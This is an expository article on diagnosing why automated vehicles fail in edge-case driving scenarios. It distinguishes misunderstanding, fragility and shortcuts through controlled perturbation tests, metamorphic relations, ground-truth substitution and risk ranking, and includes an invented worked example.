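# Telling misunderstanding from fragility when an automated vehicle fails in a driving scenario

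## What an edge case is and how a vehicle can fail in one

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Developers test it in scenarios, which are sequences of traffic scenes, where each scene is a single moment. The hardest scenarios to prepare for are called edge cases, a loose term for unusual situations that ordinary design work tends to miss. When a vehicle fails in an edge case, the cause is rarely clear from the failure alone.

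Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, describes a perception failure in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. An early perception system (the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects) had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, such as raincoats. He attributes this to training data that apparently contained no rain and no construction zones, and writes that a system with such gaps might treat anything yellow as a road sign.

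Suppose a vehicle with this kind of software fails to slow for a child in a yellow raincoat on a wet evening. It may have learned to classify yellow things as signs, in which case it will also label the child a sign in sunshine. Engineers would then need pictures of people in yellow labeled "person", and more pictures of rain would not fix the fault. Alternatively, the vehicle may detect yellow coats well on a dry day and miss them only when water and reflected red light degrade the image. Engineers would then need wet-weather data or a better combination of sensors, and sunny pictures of raincoats would help little.

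### From sensors to steering

The conventional design passes information along a chain of modules, beginning with the sensors. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) describes how the usual sensors compensate for one another's weaknesses. Cameras capture rich detail but perform poorly in glare and low light. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives precise geometry in any light, but reflective surfaces disturb it and its points are sparse at long range. Radar still measures range and speed in bad weather, but it has lower angular resolution and occasionally produces "ghost" returns from objects that are not there.

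Perception combines these readings into objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. The planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. An early error affects every later module. If perception labels the child a sign, prediction assigns it no movement because signs don't move, the planner leaves no margin for a step into the road, and control follows the plan exactly. Every module after perception works correctly, but on bad input. The vehicle would behave in much the same way if perception had labelled the child correctly but prediction had wrongly kept the child on the kerb.

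An engineer can often find the faulty module by reading the object list in the vehicle's log. The list doesn't show why the module failed, because the entry is "sign" whether the colour of the coat or the rain caused the error. Perception is also the hardest module to validate in advance. In slides on validating the chain, Koopman (2018) put three question marks beside machine learning, whereas he matched conventional software with conventional validation and planning algorithms with a "doer/checker" design, in which a simpler component checks the output of a complex one.

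An end-to-end planner replaces the chain with one learned model that turns sensor input directly into a planned path. Engineers train it largely on recordings of driving and don't write rules for stop signs or raincoats. Some of these models also output a list of detected objects, but the path need not depend on that list, so the list is much weaker evidence. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to remove, because engineers have to work out which training data will change it.

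A vision-language-action model is a driving model that takes in images and outputs a path, and can also produce text about the scene. This text can look like a readable version of the missing object list ("a child is standing at the kerb, so slow down"), but the path may not follow from it.

Testers can run any of these systems open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop testing, they feed the system a recording and score its planned path against the path the recorded vehicle took. A common score is the average distance between the two paths, (1/T) Σ‖pₜ − qₜ‖, where pₜ and qₜ are the planned and recorded positions at each of T moments. The plan never affects what comes next because the recording is fixed. In closed-loop testing, the system drives in a simulator or on a track, and the scene reacts to it.

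Open-loop and closed-loop tests can measure the same fault differently. If a planner sets its path 10 centimetres too far to the left at every step, an open-loop test reports a steady error of 10 centimetres, because it restarts each step from the recorded position. In a closed loop, each step starts where the last one ended, so the vehicle may be a metre off course after ten steps. Open-loop scores can also be too high for a planner that ignores the child, if the human driver in the recording didn't slow down either.

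### Rival definitions of an edge case

Koopman, Kane and Black define an edge case as a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention" for the vehicle to handle it safely. Their definition, which later writers have built on, appears on the Safe Autonomy blog page *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019). "Rare" is relative here, because the situation occurs often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. The design process has not captured it, and once engineers have dealt with it, it stops being an edge case. A corner case, by contrast, is a combination of normal operating conditions.

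Vater and colleagues, whose definition Rahmani and colleagues adopt, added situations that are new but not rare, such as e-scooters when they first appeared on the roads. They also distinguished edge cases from corner cases differently. In an edge case, one parameter reaches an extreme, such as very low visibility, while a corner case combines several conditions that are each normal on their own.

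Standards bodies also define the term by parameters. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's online vocabulary, defines an edge case as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare combination of two or more values. DIN's *Terms and Definitions Related to Testing of Automated Vehicle Technologies* (2019) is a joint specification, DIN SAE SPEC 91381, from the German standards institute and the engineering society SAE. Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes its definitions of both terms. It defines an edge case as a scenario in which the extreme values, or even the mere presence, of one or more parameters challenge the system's capabilities. In a corner case, the system can cope with each value separately, but together they form a rare condition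 that challenges it.

Koopman, Kane and Black give two examples that these definitions classify differently. One is an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. The other is a light haze that no human driver would remark on but that makes the vehicle's perception fail.

| Definition | Ice, low sun, traffic and pedestrian | Light haze that defeats perception |
|---|---|---|
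| Safe Autonomy | Corner case; also an edge case if it is infrequent and the combination has some new effect that needs design work | Edge case |
| Vater and colleagues | Corner case, since no single parameter is extreme | Not an edge case where haze is neither new nor rare |
| BSI | Corner case if the combination is rare, whether or not the vehicle copes | Not an edge case where haze is common |
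| DIN and SAE | Corner case if only the combination challenges the vehicle; edge case if the ice alone does; neither if it copes | Edge case |

Definitions can be inconsistent even within a single source. Rahmani and colleagues report the one-parameter rule, but a few lines later they count the combination of high speed, low visibility and a sharp turn as an edge case. Participants in a European workshop in May 2021 concluded that the definitions were diverse and imprecise (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021, *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases*).

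Much of the disagreement is about whether the term describes the road or the vehicle. BSI's wording of January 2020 referred to conditions that challenge "the capabilities of the system", but by June 2020 it mentioned only a rare parameter value. The earlier wording is more useful for diagnosing a failure, because the same road can be easy for one vehicle and hard for another. A speaker at the 2021 workshop observed that an edge case for lidar may not be one for radar. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) includes a separate "method layer" for cases that arise when a learned model reaches its own limits, for example because its training data were incomplete.

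In his 2026 essay, Koopman goes further and defines edge cases as whatever the training data under-represent, including common things such as winter parkas worn in summer. He adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle means by definition that it has met an edge case. A label this broad gives no information about a failure, since it applies to all of them. Vater and colleagues define an edge case more informatively as a rare or new situation that occurs often enough across a fleet to need specific design attention, though which situations need it still depends on the vehicle.

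### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The safety standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults. The central term in ISO 21448 is functional insufficiency, of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the developers' requirements. For example, the system cannot process an uncommon road sign because the sign is missing from the specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the limited range of a front radar (*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, 2024). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls these two kinds incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

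An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the weakness in the system's perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. Several circumstances may have to coincide to form a triggering condition. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and whatever contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance.

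The raincoat fits this description, and it also shows why diagnosis is hard. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that, under ISO 21448, developers who argue from how rarely a scenario occurs must account for the dependence between triggering conditions and scenarios. People wear raincoats when it rains, so the two candidate causes nearly always occur together in road recordings, and counting failures will not show which one is responsible.

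ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Unknown, hazardous scenarios cause the most concern, and *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the standard's goal as making that group as small as possible. The standard offers 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but no way to measure the size of the hazardous group. Size would be an incomplete guide to risk because it reflects the number of scenarios, and one frequent scenario can carry more risk than many rare ones.

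The vocabulary is also circular. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that it defines hazardous behaviour in terms of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and defines those in terms of hazardous behaviour. ISO reduces the problem by calling a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established that it can set off the failure.

The bigger limitation for choosing a repair is that one ISO category can cover both explanations of the raincoat failure, so an engineer can classify the failure correctly and still not know which pictures to collect. The introduction to the standard lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varying input as separate causes of hazard. But in the braking example, "low accuracy of perception" and "misclassification by algorithm" both count as performance insufficiencies.

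### Misunderstanding, fragility and shortcuts

To draw a finer distinction, we need a scenario in which the right manoeuvre is clear. Koopman compares two stop signs. The first is on a fixed pole, and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The vehicle should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. The second is on a loose pole held by a construction worker. The vehicle should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

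The worker with the sign is the base scenario, the plain version from which testers make variants. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one feature of that scenario. If the worker's jacket changes from orange to yellow, the vehicle should still wait, so the change is response-preserving. Moving the sign to a fixed pole is response-altering, because the vehicle should then stop and go.

**Misunderstanding** is a failure that persists when the scene changes in ways that don't affect the correct response, because the system represents the scene wrongly or applies the wrong rule. For example, a vehicle that applies the rule for a fixed stop sign to a worker holding one will stop, pause and drive on, whatever the colour of the worker's jacket or the lighting.

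**Fragility** is a failure in which the system responds to the right cause but stops doing so under some change that should not alter its response. On a clear day, a fragile vehicle waits for the worker to turn the sign, but in a light haze it drives on.

A **shortcut** is a cue that usually appears alongside the real cause of a correct manoeuvre, and that the system uses instead of that cause. Workers who hold stop signs mostly wear high-visibility jackets, so a vehicle that waits because it sees the jacket will behave correctly at most roadworks and pass the base scenario for the wrong reason. It fails when the worker has no such jacket, or when somebody wearing one leans on an ordinary stop sign and the vehicle waits indefinitely.

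A **hidden edge case** is a variant in which the vehicle fails although it passes the base scenario. Examples would be the worker without a jacket, for the vehicle that relies on jackets, and the worker in haze, for the fragile vehicle. The term describes a test result, whatever the cause. Misunderstanding can also produce a hidden edge case. For example, a vehicle that has only the rule for fixed signs passes at a fixed sign but fails when a worker holds the same sign.

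These faults can be hard to tell apart. A fragile vehicle may also represent the scene wrongly when it fails, for instance by losing track of the worker in the haze. In a misunderstanding, the error persists through changes that should make no difference, but a tester can judge this only for the changes actually tried. The same learned association can also count as a shortcut in one scene and a misunderstanding in another. For example, associating yellow with signs helps a vehicle respond correctly to yellow signs but makes it mistake a child in a yellow raincoat for a sign. Testers distinguish the faults by changing one feature at a time and observing which changes alter the manoeuvre.

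A vehicle can show misunderstanding or fragility in both rare and common scenarios. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters, and a vehicle with no rule for them would misunderstand a very rare scene. A pedestrian in a Halloween costume is nearly as unusual, but a vehicle that detects the pedestrian under a street lamp and not in shadow is fragile. School buses carry a stop sign that folds back when it does not apply, and a vehicle that stops for the folded sign has the wrong rule for a scene that occurs every school day. Haze is also common in many places, and it can be enough to reveal fragility.

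Rarity still helps determine how urgent a repair is, as does the severity of the possible outcome, but it is a poor guide to what the repair should be. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that fixing edge cases one by one may barely improve safety if the supply of rare ones is practically endless. How much a repair improves safety then depends largely on whether incidents that look unrelated share a cause. A child in a raincoat, a road worker and a cyclist in a yellow jacket would appear as three edge cases in a list ordered by rarity, but a single wrong association between yellow and road signs could cause all three failures.

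## The diagnostic procedure, step by step

No single publication appears to set out a complete procedure for telling misunderstanding, fragility and shortcuts apart, so the steps below combine several published tests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a "check-up" for learned driving models. It uses recorded frames with a pedestrian near the vehicle's path and compares the path each model plans for the original frame with its plans for two edited copies, one with the pedestrian deleted and one made to look like night. A model that slows for the pedestrian should change its plan when the pedestrian is removed and keep roughly the same plan when only the light changes. However, the check-up starts from a collection of scenes and does not look inside the model. A tester explaining a failed drive has to start from the failure and also find out which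 part of the software went wrong.

### Reproducing the failure and building a base scenario

The tester first reproduces the failure, keeping the software version, the starting speed and the movements of other road users fixed, but runs still differ. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator and could not match the vehicle's position and timing exactly between two runs of the same scenario. The tester therefore records a failure rate, such as 18 failures in 20 runs.

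Some failures may have no cause that a tester can isolate. *The Use of Edge Cases for the Development of Automated Driving* (Vanholme, 2021), a set of slides from BMW, lists as an open question whether safety-relevant defects are caused by specific factors or occur randomly. The procedure can't explain a failure that occurs at the same rate whatever the tester changes.

Next, before seeing any further results, the tester writes down the required response precisely enough for two people to check it and agree. For example, the tester writes "Come to rest at least two metres short of the pedestrian's path and wait until it is clear" rather than "Stop for the pedestrian", which is too loose.

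Software often has too many possible inputs for testers to specify the correct output for each one. In metamorphic testing, they instead specify how the outputs of two related tests should compare. *MarMot* (2023) gives the example that slightly brightening an image should leave an image classifier's output almost unchanged. It also warns that a system can satisfy such a relation and still behave incorrectly. A vehicle that hits the pedestrian in both bright and dim light passes a test for "no change", so the tester needs an absolute requirement for the base scenario as well as a comparison for each variant.

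The base scenario keeps the road layout and speeds of the failed drive but replaces anything unusual with something ordinary, for example a typical pedestrian on a dry road. It must also be a situation in which the vehicle needs to respond. In most of the 246 recorded scenes from Singapore that Yang and colleagues used, the recording vehicle was standing still, so a plan to stay still was usually correct whether or not the model had taken account of the pedestrian. They therefore gave the models the same frames with vehicle speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second, and kept only the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be.

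If the vehicle also fails the base scenario, the fault is broader than it appeared from the original incident. The tester then simplifies the scenario further until the vehicle passes, or concludes that the vehicle has no working response to pedestrians in that layout.

### Choosing what to change

A tester who lists possible changes from memory will probably list the ones that already look suspicious. A scenario model gives a more complete list. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) sorts everything in a traffic scenario into six layers. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank, 2025) keeps five of them. It drops the sixth, digital information, because its goal was to generate images, which can't show radio messages.

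| Layer | Contents | Possible perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Course and surface of the road, permanent markings, signs and traffic lights | Remove the lane marking; replace asphalt with cobblestones |
| Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps, bus shelters | Remove the shelter behind the pedestrian |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks signs, covered markings, a fallen tree lying in the road | Cover the lane marking with soil |
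| Moving objects | Vehicles, people, animals and loose objects, including those standing still | Swap the pedestrian for a person with a cart; add an unknown object; delete the pedestrian |
| Environment | Weather, lighting, wet or icy surfaces | Add heavy rain; lower the sun |

The lane marking can belong to several layers. A permanent marking is part of the road. If snow or lost cargo covers it for the whole scenario, Scholtes and colleagues record the covering as a temporary change. If falling snow gradually hides it while the vehicle approaches, they record the covering among the moving objects, because that layer holds anything whose state changes during the scenario. An unknown object usually belongs in that layer too, although a boulder that lies in the road throughout is a temporary change. Bad weather and the wet surface it leaves behind belong to the environment. Scholtes and colleagues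 put a traffic light in the road layer and its current colour in the digital layer, so a tester who uses only five layers has to record the colour somewhere else.

The layers also give a first hint about which module failed. Scholtes and colleagues note that engineers can test a planning function using only the road, its signs and the moving objects, whereas roadside structures and weather can interfere with perception. If removing a bus shelter makes the vehicle stop correctly, perception is the first module to check. Removing rain gives a weaker hint because rain also lengthens the braking distance, which the planner has to allow for.

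Changing one feature at a time is hard because features tend to change together. Real rain wets the road, darkens the sky and brings out umbrellas. In a simulator, a tester can add drops to the camera image while keeping the tyres' dry-road grip, and then do the reverse. The same problem arises when swapping objects. A person with a heavy cart normally walks more slowly than one without, so the tester gives both the same path and speed. Hubert and colleagues built a similar restriction into their generator, which uses a language model to rewrite descriptions of real scenarios. They instruct the model to edit one layer and leave the others alone, and for moving objects, to focus on either the object's characteristics or its motion. They wanted to create rare scenarios, but diagnosis needs the same kind of restricted edit.

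### Restating the required response for each variant

The layer model describes what is physically there and deliberately leaves out how anyone should behave, so the tester has to decide for each variant whether the right manoeuvre has changed. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan et al., 2025) makes this decision explicit with a sentence pattern from software testing. "Given" introduces the road type, "When" the change, and "Then" the expected behaviour. In the paper's example, given that the vehicle approaches an intersection, when the tester adds a red light, then the vehicle should slow down. Language models derived such sentences from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. The format uses "add" for things that may or may not be present, such as pedestrians, and "replace" for things that are always present in some form, such as weather.

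The expected behaviours in *AutoMT* are coarse: slow down, turn left, turn right or keep going as before. A vehicle that slows from 50 to 45 km/h and then hits the pedestrian still satisfies "slow down". For a diagnosis, the "Then" clause has to include the full requirement, such as the two-metre gap.

Two changes involving the same object can need different clauses. If the tester replaces a pedestrian in the vehicle's path with a person pushing a cart, the vehicle should still stop, so the change preserves the response. If the tester puts the cart into a lane that was empty, the vehicle should stop or steer around it instead of driving on, so the change alters the response. Replacing one class of object with another can also alter the response, for instance when an empty plastic bag replaces the pedestrian.

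The published tests set different expectations for steering and speed when the weather or lighting changes, and these are compatible because steering and speed are separate parts of the response. *DeepTest* (2017) expects the steering angle to stay nearly the same under any lighting or weather, and *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes a relation that changes the weather to snow while keeping the lane's direction and angle. For speed, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) expects the vehicle to slow down when day becomes night. Both kinds of expectation can be written in the terms of *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), where a quantity may have to stay within a small threshold, increase or decrease.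 In heavy rain, the path should stay the same and the approach speed should often decrease.

A vehicle braking from speed v needs about v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With an illustrative μ of 0.7 on a dry road, a vehicle at 50 km/h stops in about 14 metres, not counting the delay before it brakes. If rain reduces μ to 0.4, it needs about 25 metres, and it would have to approach at 38 km/h to stop within 14 metres. A tester who assumed that rain should not change the vehicle's response at all would record that slower approach as a fault and might accept a dangerous approach at 50 km/h.

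The tester also has to decide how much deviation to allow. *DeepTest* notes that a strict limit produces many false alarms and a loose one misses real faults, so it allows variation within the range of the model's errors on the original images. A similar rule works for whole manoeuvres. If the stopping point already varies by 40 centimetres between runs of the base scenario, a 30-centimetre shift in a variant is not evidence of a fault.

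Deletions need the most thought because the tester has to know which objects matter. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in vision-language-action models, classifies visible objects as active, dormant or distractors. Active objects cause the vehicle's current behaviour, so deleting one should change that behaviour. Distractors are conspicuous but have no effect, so deleting one should leave the behaviour unchanged. The term "dormant" suggests an object that has no influence now but could gain some, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead of a stopped delivery van that is already holding the vehicle back. A tester who deletes the van might wrongly expect the vehicle to drive on, when it should still wait for the pedestrian.

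### Semantic and covariate shifts

A change can also be more or less unfamiliar to a learned model, depending on the model's training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) distinguishes two ways an image can fall outside those data. In a semantic shift, a new kind of object appears in a scene that otherwise looks familiar. In a covariate shift, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, as in fog.

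They define semantic and covariate shifts with probabilities estimated from the training set. In a semantic shift, the object's label and the patch of image containing it both have probabilities close to zero, while the image as a whole remains probable. In a covariate shift, the whole image has a probability close to zero, but its labels do not. In their example, a model is trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no aeroplanes or bad weather. An aeroplane on the road would then be a semantic shift, and rain would be a covariate shift. The two can also occur together, and Schmidt and colleagues produced such cases by adding fog to Lost and Found, a set of images used to test the detection of unexpected objects.

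Semantic and covariate shifts describe how a scene differs from the training data, while misunderstanding and fragility describe what the vehicle does, so a semantic shift does not always lead to misunderstanding, nor a covariate shift to fragility. A covariate shift such as a wet road can produce a misunderstanding if the vehicle treats every bright reflection as a lane boundary. A new type of scooter is a semantic shift, but a vehicle that recognises it by day and loses it at dusk is fragile. Some changes are neither kind of shift. Removing the lane marking, for example, is a shift only if the training data contain few unmarked roads.

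The distinction is more useful for choosing a repair, since it indicates whether to collect data on new objects or new conditions. By Schmidt and colleagues' definition, a case stops being a corner case once the training set includes it. The model may still fail on it, though, so the tester has to run the failed variant again after retraining.

### Repeating runs and combining changes

A single pass or failure says little when runs differ. Suppose the vehicle stops in k of n runs. With p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval for its true stopping rate is

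[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 20 stops in 20 runs, the interval extends from 84% to 100%. Twenty runs are enough to detect a large drop but not a small one. A vehicle that stops 90% of the time will still stop in all 20 runs about one time in eight. Small drops matter on public roads, but a clean result at this stage means only that the change is unlikely to explain a frequent failure.

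Testing many changes produces false alarms. A tester who tries 20 harmless changes and flags every result that would arise by chance 5% of the time should expect about one. Repeating the test with new runs for each flagged change removes most of them. Including a change that plainly shouldn't matter also helps, because it shows how much the vehicle's behaviour shifts for no good reason. Yang and colleagues use a lighting edit for this in their check-up. They divide the plan's average displacement when the pedestrian disappears by its average displacement when only the lighting changes. A ratio well above one indicates that the pedestrian affects the plan more than the lighting does.

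Changes that are harmless on their own can cause a failure together. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because three changes make eight scenarios and ten make 1,024. A tester can begin with the combination in the original failure and with pairs that often occur together on the road, such as rain and darkness.

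Multiplying the separate effects of two changes gives the combined effect to expect if they act independently. If one change reduces the stopping rate to 80% of its base value and another reduces it to 90%, both together should reduce it to about 72%. A result of 20% would suggest that the changes interact, for example because the vehicle can usually still stop when either the camera or the radar loses sight of a person, but not when both do.

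### Giving the planner the true objects

So far, the tester has changed only the outside world. In a simulator, the tester can also change what one module passes to the next. The simulator stores every object's true position, so the tester can replace perception's output with the true object list and run the failed variant again. If the vehicle now stops, the failure depended on perception. If it still doesn't stop, the planner or another later module cannot handle the scene even with correct information.

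Wan and colleagues automated this kind of substitution. Their tool first replaces the outputs of every module except the planner with ideal ones. If the violation persists, the planner is at fault. Otherwise, the tool replaces one module's output at a time until it finds the module whose ideal output prevents the violation. The tool tests the planner first because no ideal planner exists to replace it with.

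If the faulty module is not the planner, the tool then searches for the last moment when correct output from that module would still have prevented the violation, repeatedly halving the stretch of the drive that could contain it. For example, an engineer who learns that the vehicle could have stopped if it had recognised the pedestrian 1.8 seconds before impact knows which frames to examine.

The tool identified the right module for all eight real bugs that Wan and colleagues reconstructed, and for all the faults they inserted. Seven of the eight real bugs were in the planner, so the evidence on perception comes mostly from inserted faults, which may be cleaner than natural ones. The analysis took at most about 20 minutes per case, whereas Wan and colleagues report that experienced researchers on their team commonly spent half a day or a day understanding one recorded drive.

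They also assumed that only one module is at fault. They argue that companies drive up to 18,000 miles between interventions, so the chance of meeting a given bug in any one mile is below 1 in 18,000, and the chance of meeting two independent bugs is roughly the square of that. Squaring is valid only if the bugs are independent, and in edge cases they often aren't. Heavy rain, for example, can blur the camera image and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. Correcting only perception, or only the planner's estimate of grip, would then not prevent the collision. A tester who suspects a common cause should therefore also correct modules in pairs.

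Perception accuracy scores can't replace this test. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for perception errors that make a planner fail and found some that looked harmless on the usual perception metrics. A position error of half a metre may barely change an average score, yet it can make the system place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are in the road.

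### Reading the pattern

The tester can now compare results across the variants. In the table below, the vehicle "passes" the base scenario if it makes the required manoeuvre at a high rate, and "passes" a variant if it does so at about the same rate as in the base scenario.

| Base scenario | Response-preserving changes | Response-altering changes | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes all | Passes | No finding for the changes tried |
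| Passes | Fails more often as one change, such as rain, gets stronger | Passes | Fragility towards that change |
| Passes | Fails when an incidental cue disappears | Repeats the old manoeuvre when the real cause disappears and the cue remains | Shortcut |
| Passes | Fails with one kind of object, and keeps failing when colour, light and background vary | Passes with ordinary objects | Misunderstanding of that kind of object |
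| Fails | Fails all | Passes or fails | Misunderstanding of the basic scene |
| Mixed results | Intervals overlap widely with the base scenario | Mixed results | No finding until the tester has more runs |

Fragility and the misunderstanding of one kind of object look the same at first, because in both cases the vehicle passes the base scenario and fails a variant. At that point, both are hidden edge cases. To separate them, the tester starts from the failed variant and changes its other features. If the failure persists, that is not quite enough to show misunderstanding, because a vehicle that misses pedestrians in heavy rain may miss them whatever the colour of their coats. Varying the strength of the original change gives better evidence. If the vehicle stops again in lighter rain, it responds to pedestrians until the image becomes too poor, which suggests fragility. If it fails for every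 cart, large or small, and its object list contains the same wrong label each time, misunderstanding is the better explanation.

The true object list shows whether the fault is in perception or the planner, but not whether it is a misunderstanding or fragility. A misunderstanding can be a wrong label in perception or a wrong rule in the planner. Fragility can also occur in either, for example in a planner that switches between two nearly equal options when a pedestrian's position shifts by a few centimetres.

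### A worked example

This case and its numbers are invented. An automated vehicle failed to stop for a person pushing a loaded cart across a wet road with no lane markings. In the base scenario, an ordinary pedestrian crosses a dry, marked road at the same place and speed. The tester changes one feature at a time and runs each scenario 20 times.

| Scenario | Stops in 20 runs | 95% Wilson interval |
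|---|---|---|
| Base scenario | 20 | 84–100% |
| Without the lane marking | 19 | 76–99% |
| In heavy rain | 11 | 34–74% |
| With the loaded cart | 2 | 3–30% |

One missed stop without the marking is not evidence of a fault. The tester next removes the marking in heavy rain to find out whether its absence matters in combination with the rain. If the two changes act independently, the vehicle should stop in about 0.95 × 0.55, or 52%, of runs, which is roughly 10 in 20. It stops in 10, so the tester rules out the marking as part of the explanation.

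The failures in rain have at least two possible causes. The vehicle may detect the pedestrian too late, or it may detect the pedestrian in time but brake as though the road were dry. When given the true object list, it stops in 19 of 20 rainy runs, which suggests that the fault is in perception. Without the list, it stops in 17 runs in moderate rain, so failures become more common as the rain gets heavier, and the tester records fragility. If the vehicle had still stopped only 11 times with the true list, the likely fault would have been a planner that used its dry-road braking distance on every wet road. The tester would then record a misunderstanding, even though the failures appeared in rain.

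For the cart, the tester starts from the dry, marked road and tries an empty cart, a red cart, a cart that the person pulls, and evening light. In 20 runs of each variant, the vehicle stops one to three times. The person and cart appear in the object list as a single parked trailer. When the tester supplies the true list, the vehicle stops 19 times, so the tester records a misunderstanding in perception. The empty cart is the most informative variant because it leaves the person's body in view. If the vehicle had stopped for it in 16 runs, the load would probably have been hiding the person, and the finding would have been fragility to occlusion.

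To check the 20 stops in the base scenario, the tester deletes the pedestrian and changes nothing else. The vehicle should then drive on. If it stops once in 20 runs (1–24%), the pedestrian caused nearly all the earlier stops. If it stops in 17 (64–95%), it was stopping for something else, perhaps a bus shelter or a crossing stored in its map.

If the vehicle stopped 17 times, the tester would have to reconsider the other results. A vehicle that stops for a shelter should also stop when a cart is in the road, unless the cart hides the shelter from the camera. Rain might also be obscuring the shelter more than the pedestrian. To find out how much the pedestrian matters, the tester would put the pedestrian back, remove the shelter and run the tests again. If the vehicle drives on, it was using the shelter as a shortcut and ignoring the pedestrian. If it stops, it responds to both the pedestrian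 and the shelter, and brakes needlessly when the road is empty.

This check is worth making even on systems with good scores. Yang and colleagues tested six released models and found 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's later position. In only 15 of them (1.9%) did restoring the pedestrian both move the plan by at least half a metre and add at least half a metre of clearance. The results show that a model can have a respectable score while the pedestrian hardly affects its plan, for example because it plans short paths everywhere. They don't show that the models would have hit anyone, because the tests were open-loop and used edited images.

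### Ranking confirmed faults

The tester now has two faults and needs to decide which one engineers should repair first. Vanholme describes three tasks for this stage. The first is to run nearby tests to find which ranges of values produce the defect. In the example, this would mean finding how much rain it takes and which wheeled objects count as carts. The second is to estimate severity, from material damage through injury to death, and the third is to estimate exposure, which is how often vehicles meet such conditions. Vanholme uses accident databases for severity and customer data, among other sources, for exposure.

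A rough harm rate is the number of encounters per kilometre times the chance of failure per encounter times the chance that a failure is fatal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fleet meets a person pushing a cart across its path once in 2 million kilometres and a pedestrian crossing in heavy rain once in 500,000, and that one failure in ten is fatal. The cart fault, with a 90% failure rate, would cause one death per 22 million kilometres. The rain fault has a failure rate of only 45% but would cause one death per 11 million kilometres, so it takes priority.

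This order barely holds across the intervals from 20 runs, which are one death per 8–19 million kilometres for rain and one per 21–29 million for carts. Errors in the exposure estimates could easily reverse the order, and few testers know how often their vehicles will meet carts.

Vanholme compares such results with human driving, using the 2016 German figure of one fatal accident per 226 million kilometres. Both invented faults are far worse than that. In his slides, he also judges whether a defect is acceptable by adding its risk to that of all other defects, so a developer can't divide one large risk into many small ones and approve each separately. The diagnosis affects that sum. If the system also mislabels people with wheelchairs and pushchairs as "parked trailer", the exposure of the cart fault is the total for all of them and may exceed that of the rain fault.

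### Whether behaviour can separate understanding from robustness

The main objection to the procedure is that it infers an internal cause from outward behaviour. A vehicle that does not understand carts and one that understands them but easily loses track of them may both stop in 2 of 20 runs. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) raises a similar problem for driving models that use language. It argues that standard driving metrics are confounded and cannot show whether better driving comes from causal reasoning or from shortcuts.

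A vehicle's behaviour can also stay the same despite a perception error. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a vehicle that falsely detects a traffic cone on either side of its path. It drives between them exactly as it would on an empty road, but the planner assigns a higher cost to that path. The same paper distinguishes perception errors that leave the planner's comparison of options unchanged from errors that change the planning problem. A test that records only the manoeuvre would miss the false cones, and if the gap between them were slightly narrower, the vehicle might brake unnecessarily.

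The objection is right about any single result and about overall scores, but it is weaker against a set of paired changes. The two explanations predict the same stopping rate for the loaded cart but different rates for the variants. A vehicle that loses track of carts should do better when the cart is small, close and well lit, while one that mistakes carts for trailers should do no better.

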